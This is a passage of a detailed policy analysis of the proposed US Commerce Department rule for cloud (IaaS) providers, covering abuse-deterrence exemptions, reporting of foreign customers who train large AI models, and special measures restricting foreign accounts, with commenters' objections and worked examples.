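The rule text does not assign weights to these factors or set a passing standard. It calls cooperation with law enforcement "voluntary", but a provider that needs an exemption might find it hard to refuse a request.

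An exempt provider would have to send annual notices about updates to its program and report significant changes when they occur. The Secretary could revoke the exemption "at any time", including to impose special measures on particular countries or persons.

The Department had not decided which security practices would earn an exemption. It asked commenters whether suitable best practices existed, such as better management of event logs. Voci suggested aligning the programs with technologies that federal agencies must use, including log management and software that detects intrusions on individual machines. Those technologies mainly protect an organization's own systems, but a deterrence program has to detect customers who attack others.

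The best practices that several providers drafted for Kelly and Saade's working group are more relevant. They include scoring new accounts for fraud risk, acting on reports from trusted outsiders and holding resellers accountable for patterns of abuse. Providers would also refuse prepaid cards and cryptocurrency unless the payment came through a platform that must identify its customers.

### What an exemption would cover

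An exempt provider would still have to report AI training and would still be subject to the rule's enforcement section. If it learned that a foreign customer was training a covered model, it would have to report the customer's name, address, payment details and beneficial owners. It could also face penalties for false statements in its application or annual notices.

It is less clear whether the Department could still inspect an exempt provider under section 7.305. The proposal describes the exemption in four ways.

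| Passage | Sections waived for the provider | Inspections waived? |
|---|---|---|
| 7.306(a) | The whole subpart except 7.308 and 7.309 | Yes |
| 7.306(b) | 7.302 and 7.304 | No |
| 7.306(e) | 7.302, 7.304 and 7.305 | Yes |
| Preamble | 7.302 through 7.305 | Yes |

The Department probably meant to waive inspections, since three of the four passages do so and paragraph (e) sets out the procedure for granting an exemption. That would be odd, because the Department could inspect a provider's identity checks but not the monitoring that replaced them. It would have to rely on the provider's own notices and whatever it learned elsewhere. The Department could have kept its power to assess exempt providers and applied it to their deterrence programs.

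Foreign resellers would need separate findings under paragraphs (b) and (e). If the American provider in the earlier example received an exemption, it would still have to make the Dutch hosting company identify its customers until the Secretary found that the Dutch company also followed good security practices. A provider with 200 foreign resellers might need 200 more findings, and the Secretary would have to consult the same four officials before making each one.

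The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted one exemption to cover all of a provider's resellers. The provider must already monitor its resellers' accounts for misuse as part of its program, which supports the request. Kelly and Saade note that resellers usually have their customers' details but cannot see what the customers do. A reseller applying for its own exemption would presumably have to rely on the provider's monitoring, so the Secretary would review the same system twice.

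But a blanket exemption would let the Dutch company stop keeping identity records on its customers, and the American provider might have none either. The Department could have solved this by extending the exemption only to resellers that keep basic payment and contact details.

Paragraph (a) also lets the Secretary exempt a type of account, such as free trials with very little computing power. The application procedure covers only providers and their foreign resellers, so it is unclear from the rule text how anyone would request such an exemption.

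### Whether applying would be worth the risk

The US-China Business Council, an association of American companies that do business with China, was unsure whether a company could start with a deterrence program or would first have to build an identification program and then seek an exemption. The rule text sets no deadline for the Secretary's decision and does not suspend the identification duties while an application is pending.

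Suppose the Department had published a final rule on 1 June 2025 and required compliance a year later. A provider that applied for an exemption in September and was refused the following May would have had about a month to build an identification program. To be safe, it would have had to build the identification program and the abuse deterrence program at the same time, which would defeat much of the purpose of the exemption.

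CCIA predicted that many companies would choose identification programs it considered ineffective, because they could lose an exemption without notice, an appeal or a grace period. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought a deterrence program might cost more than the identity checks it replaced. It asked for a timetable, detailed standards, examples of red flags and a way to contest a revocation.

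The coalition also objected that one category of red flag, suspicious identity information, depends on data that the exemption is supposed to spare providers from collecting. That objection is weaker, since the category is only an example and providers can use the payment details they already have.

Voci proposed that applicants not have to build an identification program while the Secretary considers their application or an appeal, and that they then have at least two years to build one. This would protect serious applicants, but a provider could submit a hopeless application to delay identity checks for years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024), in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation*, offered a better version that would pause the deadline only for good-faith efforts and start the ordinary one-year period if those efforts failed.

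Voci and the Institute for Security and Technology wanted providers to have a chance to fix a deficient abuse deterrence program before losing an exemption. The Department should have accepted this, because it already offered to let providers fix flawed identification programs, and refusing exempt providers the same chance would make seeking an exemption the riskier choice. It could still have kept the power to revoke an exemption immediately in an emergency.

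### Monitoring as a substitute for identity checks

Most of the industry wanted deterrence programs to be more than an exception. CCIA asked the Department to make them the primary way to address abuse, and the Software & Information Industry Association wanted them to replace identification programs. The Institute for Security and Technology recommended that the "presumption be flipped" in favor of deterrence programs. In a joint letter published by CCIA (2024), eleven associations asked for greater emphasis on the exemption and wrote that many of their members already analyze customers' behavior and have processes to stop suspicious activity.

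The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted the government and industry to develop best practices first and consider identity checks only afterwards. It relied on the 2023 report by the advisory committee NSTAC, which had recommended that order. The White House had asked NSTAC to study what companies could do voluntarily, which probably explains why the committee preferred best practices to a new legal duty.

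The best argument for monitoring is that it covers every customer. The proposed identity checks focus on foreigners, so an attacker has a reason to pose as an American, as the card thief did, but monitoring could still detect the scanning. Monitoring also continues after the account opens, while an identity check mostly tests what the customer claims at the start.

However, monitoring helps investigators less. One purpose of the 2021 order was to ensure that providers could tell investigators who had rented a server. An exempt provider would have no duty under section 7.302 to verify that person's identity or keep records for two years. Kelly and Saade accept that the recordkeeping requirements would help close this gap, but they consider it more important to keep attackers off American servers. The Department could have pursued both aims by requiring exempt providers to keep the payment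 details and connection logs they already collect.

Monitoring can also harm innocent customers when a provider mistakes legitimate use for abuse and interrupts it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* that providers have limited legal protection when they make this mistake. Section 7.306 would encourage providers to act on suspicion but would not add protection for honest mistakes.

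The two approaches overlap. Some providers already ask suspicious customers for identification, and the working group's best practices rely on payment platforms to identify people who use cryptocurrency. The practical choice is between checking all foreign customers and checking risky customers of any nationality. Checking risky customers would probably catch more attackers per check, if the provider's monitoring can tell which customers are risky.

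ITIF said the exemption structure was backwards. It wanted clear, broad exemptions for companies with good security and extra duties for those that do too little. This would spare careful providers an uncertain application, but the Department would have to find the careless ones itself, whereas the proposed rule makes a provider that wants an exemption supply the evidence.

Some commenters on the 2021 advance notice opposed all exemptions because they thought exemptions would defeat the order's purpose. The Department was entitled to include exemptions because the order expressly allowed them, but the commenters had a reasonable concern about who would benefit. Voci wrote that small providers often cannot afford advanced tools for detecting fraud and analyzing logs. Without effective help from a consortium, the exemptions might have gone mainly to the largest companies, leaving small hosts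 to carry out the identity checks.

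## Reporting foreign customers who train large AI models

A provider exempt from the identity checks would still have to tell the Department of Commerce when a foreign customer uses its machines to train a powerful AI model. Section 7.308 of the proposed rule would require a report whenever a provider has "knowledge" of a covered transaction, meaning a deal by or for a foreign person that results, or could result, in the training of a covered model.

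Section 7.308 would not require a waiting period or the Department's approval before training, so a customer could start its run before the provider had filed a report.

### Which models count

Training sets the numbers inside an AI model, called parameters or weights, by running large amounts of data through it. The proposed rule covers a model only if its capabilities could aid or automate malicious cyber activity, such as finding software vulnerabilities, choosing targets or controlling hacked machines remotely. The model must also either meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern".

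The Department took the term "dual-use foundation model" from the 2023 order. Such a model:

- learned from broad data, generally without people labeling the data first
- has at least tens of billions of parameters
- works across a wide range of contexts
- performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

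A developer could not avoid the definition by adding safeguards that block dangerous answers.

The ChinaTalk newsletter article *Can BIS Control the Cloud* described the definition as somewhat circular and noted that "tens of billions of parameters" is its only explicit threshold. A model can also meet the definition by having "technical parameters of concern", but the proposed rule does not define that phrase, so a provider could not use it to rule any model out.

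The capability test would not narrow the reporting requirement much. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thought that any model able to write computer code is potentially capable of malicious cyber activity, and most recent language models can write code. They added that developers often don't understand a model's dangerous capabilities until after extensive testing or even release. But a provider would have to judge those capabilities before the model existed. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* warned that under a broad definition, the Department might receive reports on nearly every foreign party training a model.

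The list of capabilities also includes generating disinformation, which fits badly with the rule's definition of malicious cyber activity. That definition covers attempts to compromise computer systems and the information on them, and a false news story compromises neither.

The Department planned to set the details later, in "interpretive rules" published in the Federal Register. A model would count if it met the technical conditions in those rules, which might include the amount of computing power used in pre-training, the main first stage of training. But the rule text uses "if" rather than "only if", so a model that did not meet the conditions might still count under the general definition. The technical criteria that SIIA wanted would remove this uncertainty, because only models that met them would count.

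Agencies can usually issue interpretive rules without asking for public comment, which would let the Department keep up with rapid changes in AI. But such rules normally explain existing duties, not create new ones, and the Department called its future technical conditions "binding". A provider penalized under a new threshold could argue that the Department had imposed a duty without the required comment period.

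### The interim computing threshold

The proposed rule sets no computing threshold. The 2023 order set an interim test, which covered models that needed more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and trained on a single-site cluster with a maximum capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The test lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Suppose an accelerator, a chip designed for AI work, can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and training uses 40 percent of that capacity. Each accelerator then performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, and 100,000 of them perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup>. At that rate, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

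| Accelerators at one site | Maximum capacity per second | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Large enough cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 29 days | Yes |
| 90,000 | 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 32 days | No |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>19</sup> | 289 days | No |

A customer could therefore have avoided the test by renting 10 percent fewer accelerators and waiting three more days. The White House also didn't specify the numerical precision of the operations. Many accelerators run about twice as fast with less precise numbers, so 50,000 of them might have met the capacity test.

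The order was stricter with companies developing their own models in the United States. They had to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whatever cluster they used, and large clusters had to be reported separately. An American company training on 90,000 accelerators would have had to report its model, but a cloud provider would not have had to report a French customer doing the same.

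No publicly known model had reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations when President Biden signed the order in October 2023. Some models have since passed that level, but leading developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use, so there is no reliable count of these models for 2026.

### Which deals count

The rule text defines a transaction as any transfer of value, "whether proposed or completed". It includes investments as well as ordinary sales. The Department gave four examples of covered transactions:

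1. A foreign company signs an agreement to train a covered model on a US provider's machines.
2. A US company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in credits for computing time. It has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model.
3. A US company agrees to train a model for a foreign company. The planned model is not a covered model, but after training starts, changes in the procedure or new findings about its capabilities suggest that it will be. The deal then becomes a covered transaction.
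4. A US company trains a covered model for a foreign company on machines housed in a third company's building. The company doing the training must report it.

The last three examples describe the reporting company only as a US person, but section 7.308 requires US IaaS providers to report. A company that trains a model for a client sells a finished product, and the client may never run any software on the machines. If the company doesn't also sell IaaS, the rule text doesn't require it to report, even though the Department made it responsible in the fourth example.

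In the preamble, the Department described violations more broadly than Section 7.308, which covers only training. It said a provider would violate the rule by failing to report a deal that might lead to a customer "obtaining or using" a covered model, when the provider "knows or should know" about it. That would include renting servers to someone who only wants to run a finished model.

SIIA objected most to the words "could result". It argued that almost any purchase of computing power could eventually lead to the training of a large model, so providers would have to investigate virtually every customer. SIIA wanted the rule to cover only the use of services "by a foreign person that results in" such training. That wording would exclude the third and fourth examples, in which an American company does the training. It would also make reports hard to require before a training run had produced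 anything. Replacing "could result" with "is likely to result" would have met the main objection without creating either problem.

### What a provider knows and can see

The Department borrowed its definition of knowledge from the export control rules. Under that definition, a provider knows something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and officials can infer this awareness from willful avoidance or conscious disregard of the facts. The law firm Gibson Dunn noted in *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* that companies familiar with export controls and sanctions would recognize much of the proposal's language.

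Suppose a French company known for its language models reserves 100,000 accelerators at one site for two months, soon after announcing plans for a new flagship model. Even without seeing the company's code, the provider is surely aware of a high probability that the company will train a large model. If managers had told the sales team never to ask what big customers were planning, the Department could treat that as willful avoidance. If a drug company reserved the same machines to simulate molecules, the provider would not be aware of any such probability.

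However, the words "could result" weaken this standard. A provider that rents out 100,000 accelerators knows that the customer could train a large model, even if it doesn't know what the customer will do. Read literally, the rule would require a report on the drug company too.

SIIA argued that providers cannot see their customers' models, capabilities or training practices. Normally, they can see only how much computing capacity a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure. This is a serious objection to a definition based on capabilities, but a much weaker one to a definition based on the amount of computing used.

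Even at full capacity, 100,000 accelerators need 11.6 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A provider could therefore rule out any shorter rental of that size without looking at the customer's work. For longer rentals, it would have to ask what the accelerators were for, because customers also use them for scientific simulations and running finished models. If a customer lied, the provider would not have knowledge of a covered transaction unless other facts contradicted the answer.

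Feldgoise and Dohmen gave advice similar to SIIA's request for criteria that providers can see. They considered a computing threshold imperfect but probably the best option, and suggested that providers screen for use above it. A threshold set too low would produce more reports than officials could review, while one set too high would miss smaller models with dangerous capabilities. The threshold would also need regular revision, since developers have strong incentives to train models with less computing.

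Section 7.308 does not expressly require providers to monitor their customers. But providers must describe on the certification form their procedures for identifying foreign persons who train covered models, so the Department evidently expected them to have some. The Department also asked commenters which red flags should create a presumption that a customer is training such a model. A list of red flags would have helped providers more than the definition does.

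### What to report and when

For the foreign customer, the report would repeat most of the details that section 7.302 requires, including names, addresses, payment sources and a log of IP addresses. It would add the "ultimate" beneficial owner, a term the rule text does not define, and, for a company, the location from which the training request came. For the training run, the provider would report:

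- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the type of accelerator
- policies for storing the trained weights securely and controlling access to them
- any security breach or insider incident in the past four years that led to unauthorized access to weights or source code, or to other major damage.

The last two items matter because anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model. The rule text does not specify whether these items concern the customer's security or the provider's. The customer usually owns the weights, but they may be stored on the provider's machines.

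In the preamble, the Department mentioned only the customer's details and the existence of the training run. The rule text has a longer list of information to be reported, but it omits the model's intended use. Officials would learn who was training a large model and how much computing it took, but little about whether the customer intended harm.

The provider would have to certify that the report was true, correct and complete. SIIA called the duty almost impossible to meet because providers have no information about customers' training or security practices. Providers could ask their customers, but they would then be certifying answers they could not check. The Department could have let customers certify this information themselves.

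| Filing | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Provider's first report to the Department | 15 calendar days after the covered transaction, or after the provider has knowledge of it |
| Foreign reseller's report to the provider | 15 calendar days after the covered transaction, or after the provider or reseller has knowledge of it |
| Provider's delivery of the reseller's report to the Department | 30 calendar days after the covered transaction |
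| Answer to a request for more information | 15 calendar days after receiving the request |
| Correction of a report that was inaccurate when filed | 15 calendar days after the provider has knowledge of the inaccuracy |

The rule text does not specify which date the first deadline runs from if a provider learns about the training long after signing the deal. It must be the date the provider learned of it, since the provider has no duty to report before then.

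The 30-day deadline has no such flexibility. Suppose the Dutch reseller signs a contract on 1 March and learns on 10 April that its customer is training a covered model. It has until 25 April to tell the American provider, but the provider's report to the Department was due on 31 March. Starting the 30 days when the reseller learned of the training would have fixed this.

A training run may also take longer than the customer expected, such as three months instead of one. The estimate was accurate when the provider filed it, so section 7.308 does not require a correction. But under section 7.309, a statement to the Department remains in effect until the provider updates it, so a cautious provider would send a correction anyway.

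### Resellers that do not report

American providers would have to require their foreign resellers to report covered transactions. They could supply a reseller only after making "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that it complied. A reseller that failed to report would get a chance to fix the problem before the provider had to suspend it.

The suspension would cover all the IaaS products the provider supplies to the reseller, including those unrelated to AI. If the Dutch company failed to report one training run, all its web-hosting customers could lose their servers. That gives the company a strong reason to report, but most of the people harmed by a suspension would have had nothing to do with the training.

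Most resellers would never have anything to report, because they don't rent enough accelerators to train a large model. A provider that received no reports would have trouble telling whether a reseller had nothing to report or was ignoring the duty. An annual statement from the reseller that it had nothing to report would have given the provider some evidence and taken little effort.

### Fine-tuning, split runs and subsidiaries

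The rule text defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", a definition that includes fine-tuning. Suppose a Kenyan bank downloads a free model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on customer service records, using eight accelerators for two days. At the speeds assumed above, this takes about 5.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, or roughly 1/180,000 of 10<sup>26</sup>. But if the model can write code, it may well meet the general definition, in which case the provider would have to report the bank.

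SIIA wanted fine-tuning excluded and warned that including it would make the rule's scope enormous. Excluding small training runs would be better than excluding all fine-tuning, because one customer might use as much computing power to train an existing model further as another uses to train a new one. In the preamble, the Department hinted at a narrower scope by mentioning only the computing power used in pre-training as a possible condition.

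However, a limit that exempted the bank would also exempt an attacker. Feldgoise and Dohmen noted that cybercriminals had already used Llama 2, which Meta lets people download. Someone could fine-tune it to be better at hacking for a tiny fraction of the cost of training a new model, and the run would look much like the bank's to the provider.

Feldgoise and Dohmen also described a case in which a developer trains a model in several rounds, each exceeding the computing threshold, but the model becomes dangerous only in the last round. The provider could report every round if the rule used a threshold, but might not know there was anything to report until the end if the rule used a test of capabilities.

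Customers could also split a training run across sites. If the French company used 50,000 accelerators at each of two sites, neither cluster would have met the interim test, although the combined run could have exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule text doesn't require a single site, so a provider that owned both sites would have to add the two halves together if the Department's later conditions allowed it.

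If the sites belonged to different providers, each provider would see only half the training run. Feldgoise and Dohmen warned that developers may be able to stay below a threshold this way. Section 7.308 does not require providers to ask whether a customer is also renting elsewhere, or to compare records. The definition of a transaction includes arrangements meant to evade the special measures in section 7.307, but not those meant to avoid a report.

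*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a GovAI paper on export controls, recommends also monitoring AI computing below the reporting threshold. This would help officials notice customers who split their work to avoid being reported. It would also require collecting information about many more customers, nearly all of them legitimate.

A foreign firm might instead rent through an American subsidiary. A Delaware subsidiary of the French company is a US person, but if it trains a model for its parent, the provider must still report the transaction because it is "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person. The provider probably doesn't have to report a model that the subsidiary trains for its own business, unless the Department assumes that every subsidiary acts for its parent.

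Even the first result is uncertain, because section 7.302 exempts accounts with only US persons behind them from the entire subpart, including the reporting duty. Only individuals count as beneficial owners, so if the French parent has thousands of small shareholders and Americans run the subsidiary, the account may have no foreign beneficial owner and therefore fall outside the subpart. The same conflict arises when an American-owned company rents machines to train a model for a French client.

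The reporting requirement would also cover some American companies' research, because the definition of a foreign person includes their foreign subsidiaries. For example, an American cloud provider would have to report large training runs by an American AI company's London subsidiary.

### Confidentiality

SIIA expected many foreign customers to refuse to share details of their training practices, which they consider extremely sensitive. Providers would then have to give the government information they could not make customers supply. Customers might move to foreign providers or to their own, less secure machines. CCIA warned that the reports would damage public trust in American providers.

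The concern is reasonable, since a competitor would learn a lot from the size and timing of a training run. Section 7.308 does not specify how the Department would protect the reports. General federal law limits when officials can disclose trade secrets, but that may not reassure a foreign company worried about the American government itself.

The customer's security incidents are far more sensitive than the number of accelerators or the length of the rental, which the provider already knows. They are also the hardest item for the provider to check. Dropping them from the first report would have removed much of the objection. The Department could still have asked about them later, since section 7.308 lets it request more information about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

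SIIA also saw a conflict with the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that generally bars cloud companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process. The law protects names, addresses, telephone numbers and payment details, all of which the report would include. SIIA argued that none of the law's exceptions applied and that neither an executive order nor an agency rule can override a statute.

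SIIA was right that a rule cannot override a statute, but the Act allows disclosure with the customer's consent. A provider could require that consent in its contracts for large rentals. A court might still question whether customers had freely agreed to a term that federal rules effectively forced on them. Existing customers would not have agreed to the term. The Department would have needed to address these problems before issuing a final rule.

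SIIA, Voci and BSA all suggested separating the AI reports from the identity checks. SIIA pointed out that the identity checks had been through years of discussion and a government-commissioned study, while the AI provisions had not. This was good advice, because the Department's 2021 advance notice came two years before the AI order, so the Department had never asked the industry what providers could detect before it wrote section 7.308.

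### Whether to wait for allies

Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks but advised the Department not to require reports on AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. Allied governments might resent American officials receiving information about their companies' models. Foreign developers could avoid being reported by renting from providers outside the United States, which would hurt American companies and leave the Department with less information.

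They accepted that attackers could avoid the identity checks in the same way, but did not think those checks should wait. AI reports would also expose legitimate companies' trade secrets, which justifies more caution if the definition is broad enough to include the Kenyan bank. With a high computing threshold, however, only a few very large customers would have to decide whether to leave, and some might struggle to find as many accelerators elsewhere. Waiting for every major ally could also delay the reports indefinitely.

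More fundamentally, Feldgoise and Dohmen criticized the Department for not explaining why it wanted to monitor training at all. The harm a model causes depends largely on how people use it, and an attacker can use an existing model without training one. They suggested that the Department might target abuse more precisely by identifying where customers run dangerous models, if that is technically feasible. They also said the Department should state any other worries it had about foreign AI development.

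Monitoring how customers use models would be much more intrusive than counting accelerators, because providers would need to know what software was running and perhaps what people were asking it to do. Training reports are easier to justify as a way for the government to learn which foreign organizations are building the largest models than as a way to catch hackers. But the Department never said that identifying those organizations was the goal.

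Supporters had the same comment deadline as the industry, so they could not respond directly to its letters. *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, endorsed the proposal's aims and called for stronger enforcement. It recommended that providers submit a small random sample of cases each year to show how they had applied their identification or abuse deterrence programs to real customers. If the sample included large rentals that a provider had decided not to report, it would also help address the industry's doubts about detection.

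The Center for AI Policy also wanted reports on foreign customers whose cloud use could make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It argued that IEEPA already allowed this under a separate national emergency over weapons of mass destruction. A computing threshold designed for general-purpose models would miss many of these cases. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the 2023 order had set American developers' reporting threshold at 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. At the speeds assumed above, a customer could reach it in 29 days with 100 accelerators.

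## Restricting accounts by country or by person

Training reports would give the Department of Commerce information but no control over the customer. Section 7.307 would let the Secretary of Commerce order American providers to refuse or restrict certain foreign accounts. Such an order, which the proposed rule calls a special measure, would require evidence of malicious cyber activity, so the Secretary could not restrict a customer just for training a large model.

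### The country measure and the person measure

The Department of Commerce proposed two special measures. One would restrict accounts of foreign persons located in a particular country, and the other would restrict any account that involves a particular foreign person. Each could ban accounts or set conditions on them, and could apply to both existing and new accounts, including those of resellers. Anthony Rapa, a lawyer at Blank Rome, confirmed that the Department could restrict entire jurisdictions this way.

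The rule text gives no examples of conditions. The Secretary might, for instance, require providers to see a passport before renting servers to anyone in a certain country, or forbid a reseller from accepting anonymous payments.

The country measure depends on where customers are, not on their nationality. A measure against Russia would not affect a Russian programmer living in Berlin. The definition of a jurisdiction also includes regions and subnational territories, whoever controls them, so the Secretary could apply the measure only to an area held by separatists.

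The wording of the country measure has two faults, both from the order that Trump signed in 2021. The Secretary may make a finding against a country because many people there resell American servers to attackers, or because many attackers there rent them directly. But the measure mentions only countries with resellers. If a country's attackers all rented directly, the Secretary could make the finding but would have no country measure to impose.

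The other fault is that the measure allows restrictions on accounts held "for or on behalf of a foreign person" without requiring that person to have any connection with the country. Read literally, this wording would let the Secretary restrict every foreign customer based on a finding about one country. In the preamble, the Department wrote "such a foreign person", which limits the restriction to people in that country.

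### From a referral to a determination

The Secretary would follow these steps:

1. Open an evaluation, either on the Secretary's own initiative or after a referral from another agency or an American provider.
2. Consult the Secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence.
3. Decide whether there are "reasonable grounds" for a finding against the country or person.
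4. Issue an unclassified written determination that summarizes the evaluation.
5. Notify the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee within ten calendar days.

Providers are a good source of referrals because they receive complaints about abuse. They may also compete with the resellers they report, and section 7.307 does not require them to disclose this.

The Department wrote in the preamble that the Secretary would publish each determination in the Federal Register, but the rule text requires publication only when the Secretary extends a measure. This is probably an oversight, since providers can't comply with an order they haven't seen.

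A special measure lasts up to 365 days. The Secretary can extend it any number of times, for any length of time, by publishing a finding that it remains necessary.

The Secretary would have to weigh different factors at each stage.

| Decision | Factors |
|---|---|
| Finding against a country | Evidence that attackers obtained American IaaS from sellers there; how much malicious activity comes from the country; whether it has a treaty with the United States on sharing evidence, and how well officials have been able to get information |
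| Finding against a person | How far the person uses American IaaS for malicious activity, or sells it to people who do; how far the person's products serve legitimate businesses; whether milder action would be enough |
| Choice of measure | Competitive harm and undue costs for American providers; harm to legitimate business; effects on national security, investigations, supply chains, foreign policy, and public health or safety |

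To restrict accounts in a country, the Secretary must find that a "significant number" of people there resell or rent servers for malicious use. The rule text does not define this number or require comparing it with the size of the country's hosting industry. The Netherlands, with its many hosts, could have more malicious customers than a small country where half the hosts serve criminals. The Secretary may consider proportions as relevant information but does not have to.

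The treaty factor is sensible, because restricting accounts is more useful where investigators can't get evidence by other means. But some countries that refuse to cooperate also censor the internet, and people there may depend on foreign servers to get around the censorship.

The Secretary must consider whether milder action would be enough when the target is a person, but not when it is a country. This is odd because the question matters even more for a ban on a whole country, which would harm many more innocent customers.

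### Three starting dates

The Department gave three different dates for when a special measure begins. Suppose the Secretary issued and published a determination on 1 June.

| Provision | What happens | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 7.307(a)(4) | The Secretary imposes the measure | 1 June |
| Preamble | The determination takes effect | 1 July |
| 7.307(a)(6) | Providers must start to comply | 28 November |
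| 7.307(a)(5) | The measure ends unless the Secretary extends it | 31 May |

The provisions in the rule text are compatible if the measure exists from 1 June but does not bind anyone until 28 November, 180 days later. The 365 days would run from 1 June, so providers would have to comply for only 185 days before it expired. The preamble's date does not fit this reading.

The 180-day delay looks like a drafting mistake. Trump's order counts its 180-day delay from the date of the final identity verification rules, which would have given providers a single grace period at the start. The Department instead counted from the "issuance of determinations", which creates a new delay for each measure.

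This would make special measures nearly useless against the attackers who prompted the 2021 order, because they use a server briefly and move on. The determination would also give them six months' public warning. A provider could close the accounts voluntarily in the meantime, but it could do that without a special measure.

The delay also conflicts with the rules on resellers. A provider would have 30 days to drop a reseller that had not fixed its identification program, but six months to drop one that the Secretary had publicly linked to attacks. The Department could have solved this by counting the 180 days from the final rule, as the order does, and giving providers perhaps 30 days to act on each later determination.

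### A host that keeps renting to attackers

Suppose a hosting firm in Cyprus rents 400 servers from an American provider and resells them. In one year, investigators trace 12 break-ins to eight of those servers. The firm ignores most complaints. The provider closes the firm's account, and within a week the firm is renting from another American company.

The first provider refers the case to the Secretary, who must decide whether the firm has a "pattern of conduct" of selling American IaaS that people use for malicious activity. Twelve break-ins and a record of ignored complaints would probably be enough, although the rule sets no minimum. The Secretary would not have to show that the firm knew what its customers were doing.

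The firm might argue, as Cloudzy's chief executive did, that only 2 percent of its business is malicious. This argument would not defeat the finding, but the Secretary would have to consider the other 392 servers, which may host the websites of ordinary local businesses. The Secretary could let the firm keep its servers on condition that it verifies new customers and answers complaints within a day. If the firm broke those conditions, a ban would be easier to justify.

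A special measure would apply to all American providers at once, so it would stop the firm from moving from one to the next, which a single provider cannot do. A country measure against Cyprus would be much harder to defend, since the evidence concerns one firm.

The owner might then form a new company. The person measure applies to any account that "involves" the named person, so it could cover the new company if the determination named the owner as well as the firm. Providers would still have to recognize him, and the identity checks would help because a new foreign company would have to name its beneficial owners. But he could list a relative instead, or rent American servers through a reseller in another country, and the American provider might never find out.

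### How it compares with section 311 and sanctions

The design closely follows section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which lets the Treasury order American banks to take special measures against foreign countries, banks or types of transaction that pose a "primary money laundering concern". Section 311, in the United States Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, has the same "reasonable grounds" standard and a nearly identical factor about evidence-sharing treaties.

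Most of what the proposed rule borrows from section 311 was already in the 2021 order, but the Department seems to have also drawn on section 311 directly. It added a ten-day notice to two congressional committees, which is in section 311 but not in the order. It also left the phrase "primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern" in a heading, although the term appears nowhere else in section 7.307.

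Section 311 gives the Treasury five measures. Four require banks to keep records or collect information, and the fifth lets the Treasury prohibit or restrict accounts that give foreign banks access to the American banking system. The Treasury can impose the fifth only by regulation, which normally means publishing a proposal and taking comments. It can impose the other four by order, but the order lapses after 120 days unless a regulation replaces it.

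The Secretary of Commerce could ban accounts without proposing a regulation, and the ban could last three times as long before needing an extension. A 2021 law, reproduced by CustomsMobile, similarly lets the Treasury impose any of the five measures by order in cases involving Russian illicit finance.

The 2021 order and the proposed rule also omit two useful factors from section 311. Section 311 requires the Treasury to consider whether other countries are taking similar action. This factor would help the Secretary of Commerce judge whether a banned customer could rent elsewhere. The Treasury must also compare the volume of a country's financial transactions with the size of its economy. A similar comparison for hosting would have made "significant number" less arbitrary.

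The Department said it had looked at several sources, including the sanctions procedures of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). According to a presidential message in *House Document 119-13*, cyber sanctions come from the 2015 emergency order, which the 2021 order amended.

Sanctions are stronger and faster than special measures. They freeze the target's property under US jurisdiction and bar Americans from nearly all dealings with the target. They usually take effect immediately and have no expiry date. If the government has identified an attacker, sanctions would usually be the better choice. A special measure would suit the firm in Cyprus better, because cutting off all those dealings would be excessive if most of its customers are legitimate. Section 7.307 leaves the government free to use either.

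### Lost business

Some commenters in 2021 asked the Department to rely on existing powers, such as sanctions and its own authority over technology transactions. Others doubted that special measures would work. The Department answered that it had tried to minimize costs to American businesses while meeting the order's requirements. It had little choice about including the power, because the order required the Secretary to propose it.

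ITIF warned that such broad authority would make it harder for American cloud companies to compete abroad, where customers already worry about the US government's access to their data. It also noted that the Secretary could apparently delay special measures indefinitely because of their effects on business or foreign policy. That discretion makes a reckless ban less likely, but a Vietnamese bank choosing a cloud company for the next ten years would still have to consider the chance of losing its servers through no fault of its own.

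That risk comes almost entirely from the country measure. The Department could have reduced it by allowing bans only on named persons and limiting country measures to conditions such as stricter identity checks. Changing the available measures might have required a new executive order, but the Secretary could have announced this limit as a policy.

Industry groups sometimes favored treating countries differently. In the joint letter published by CCIA, eleven associations suggested limiting the AI training reporting requirement to countries of concern, to avoid damaging relationships with allies.

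BSA accepted that special measures might be necessary in rare circumstances. It wanted the Secretary to consider two more factors first:

- whether the government had exhausted diplomatic efforts
- whether the measure would increase the use of foreign cloud services, which would harm the American economy and make malicious activity harder to identify and disrupt.

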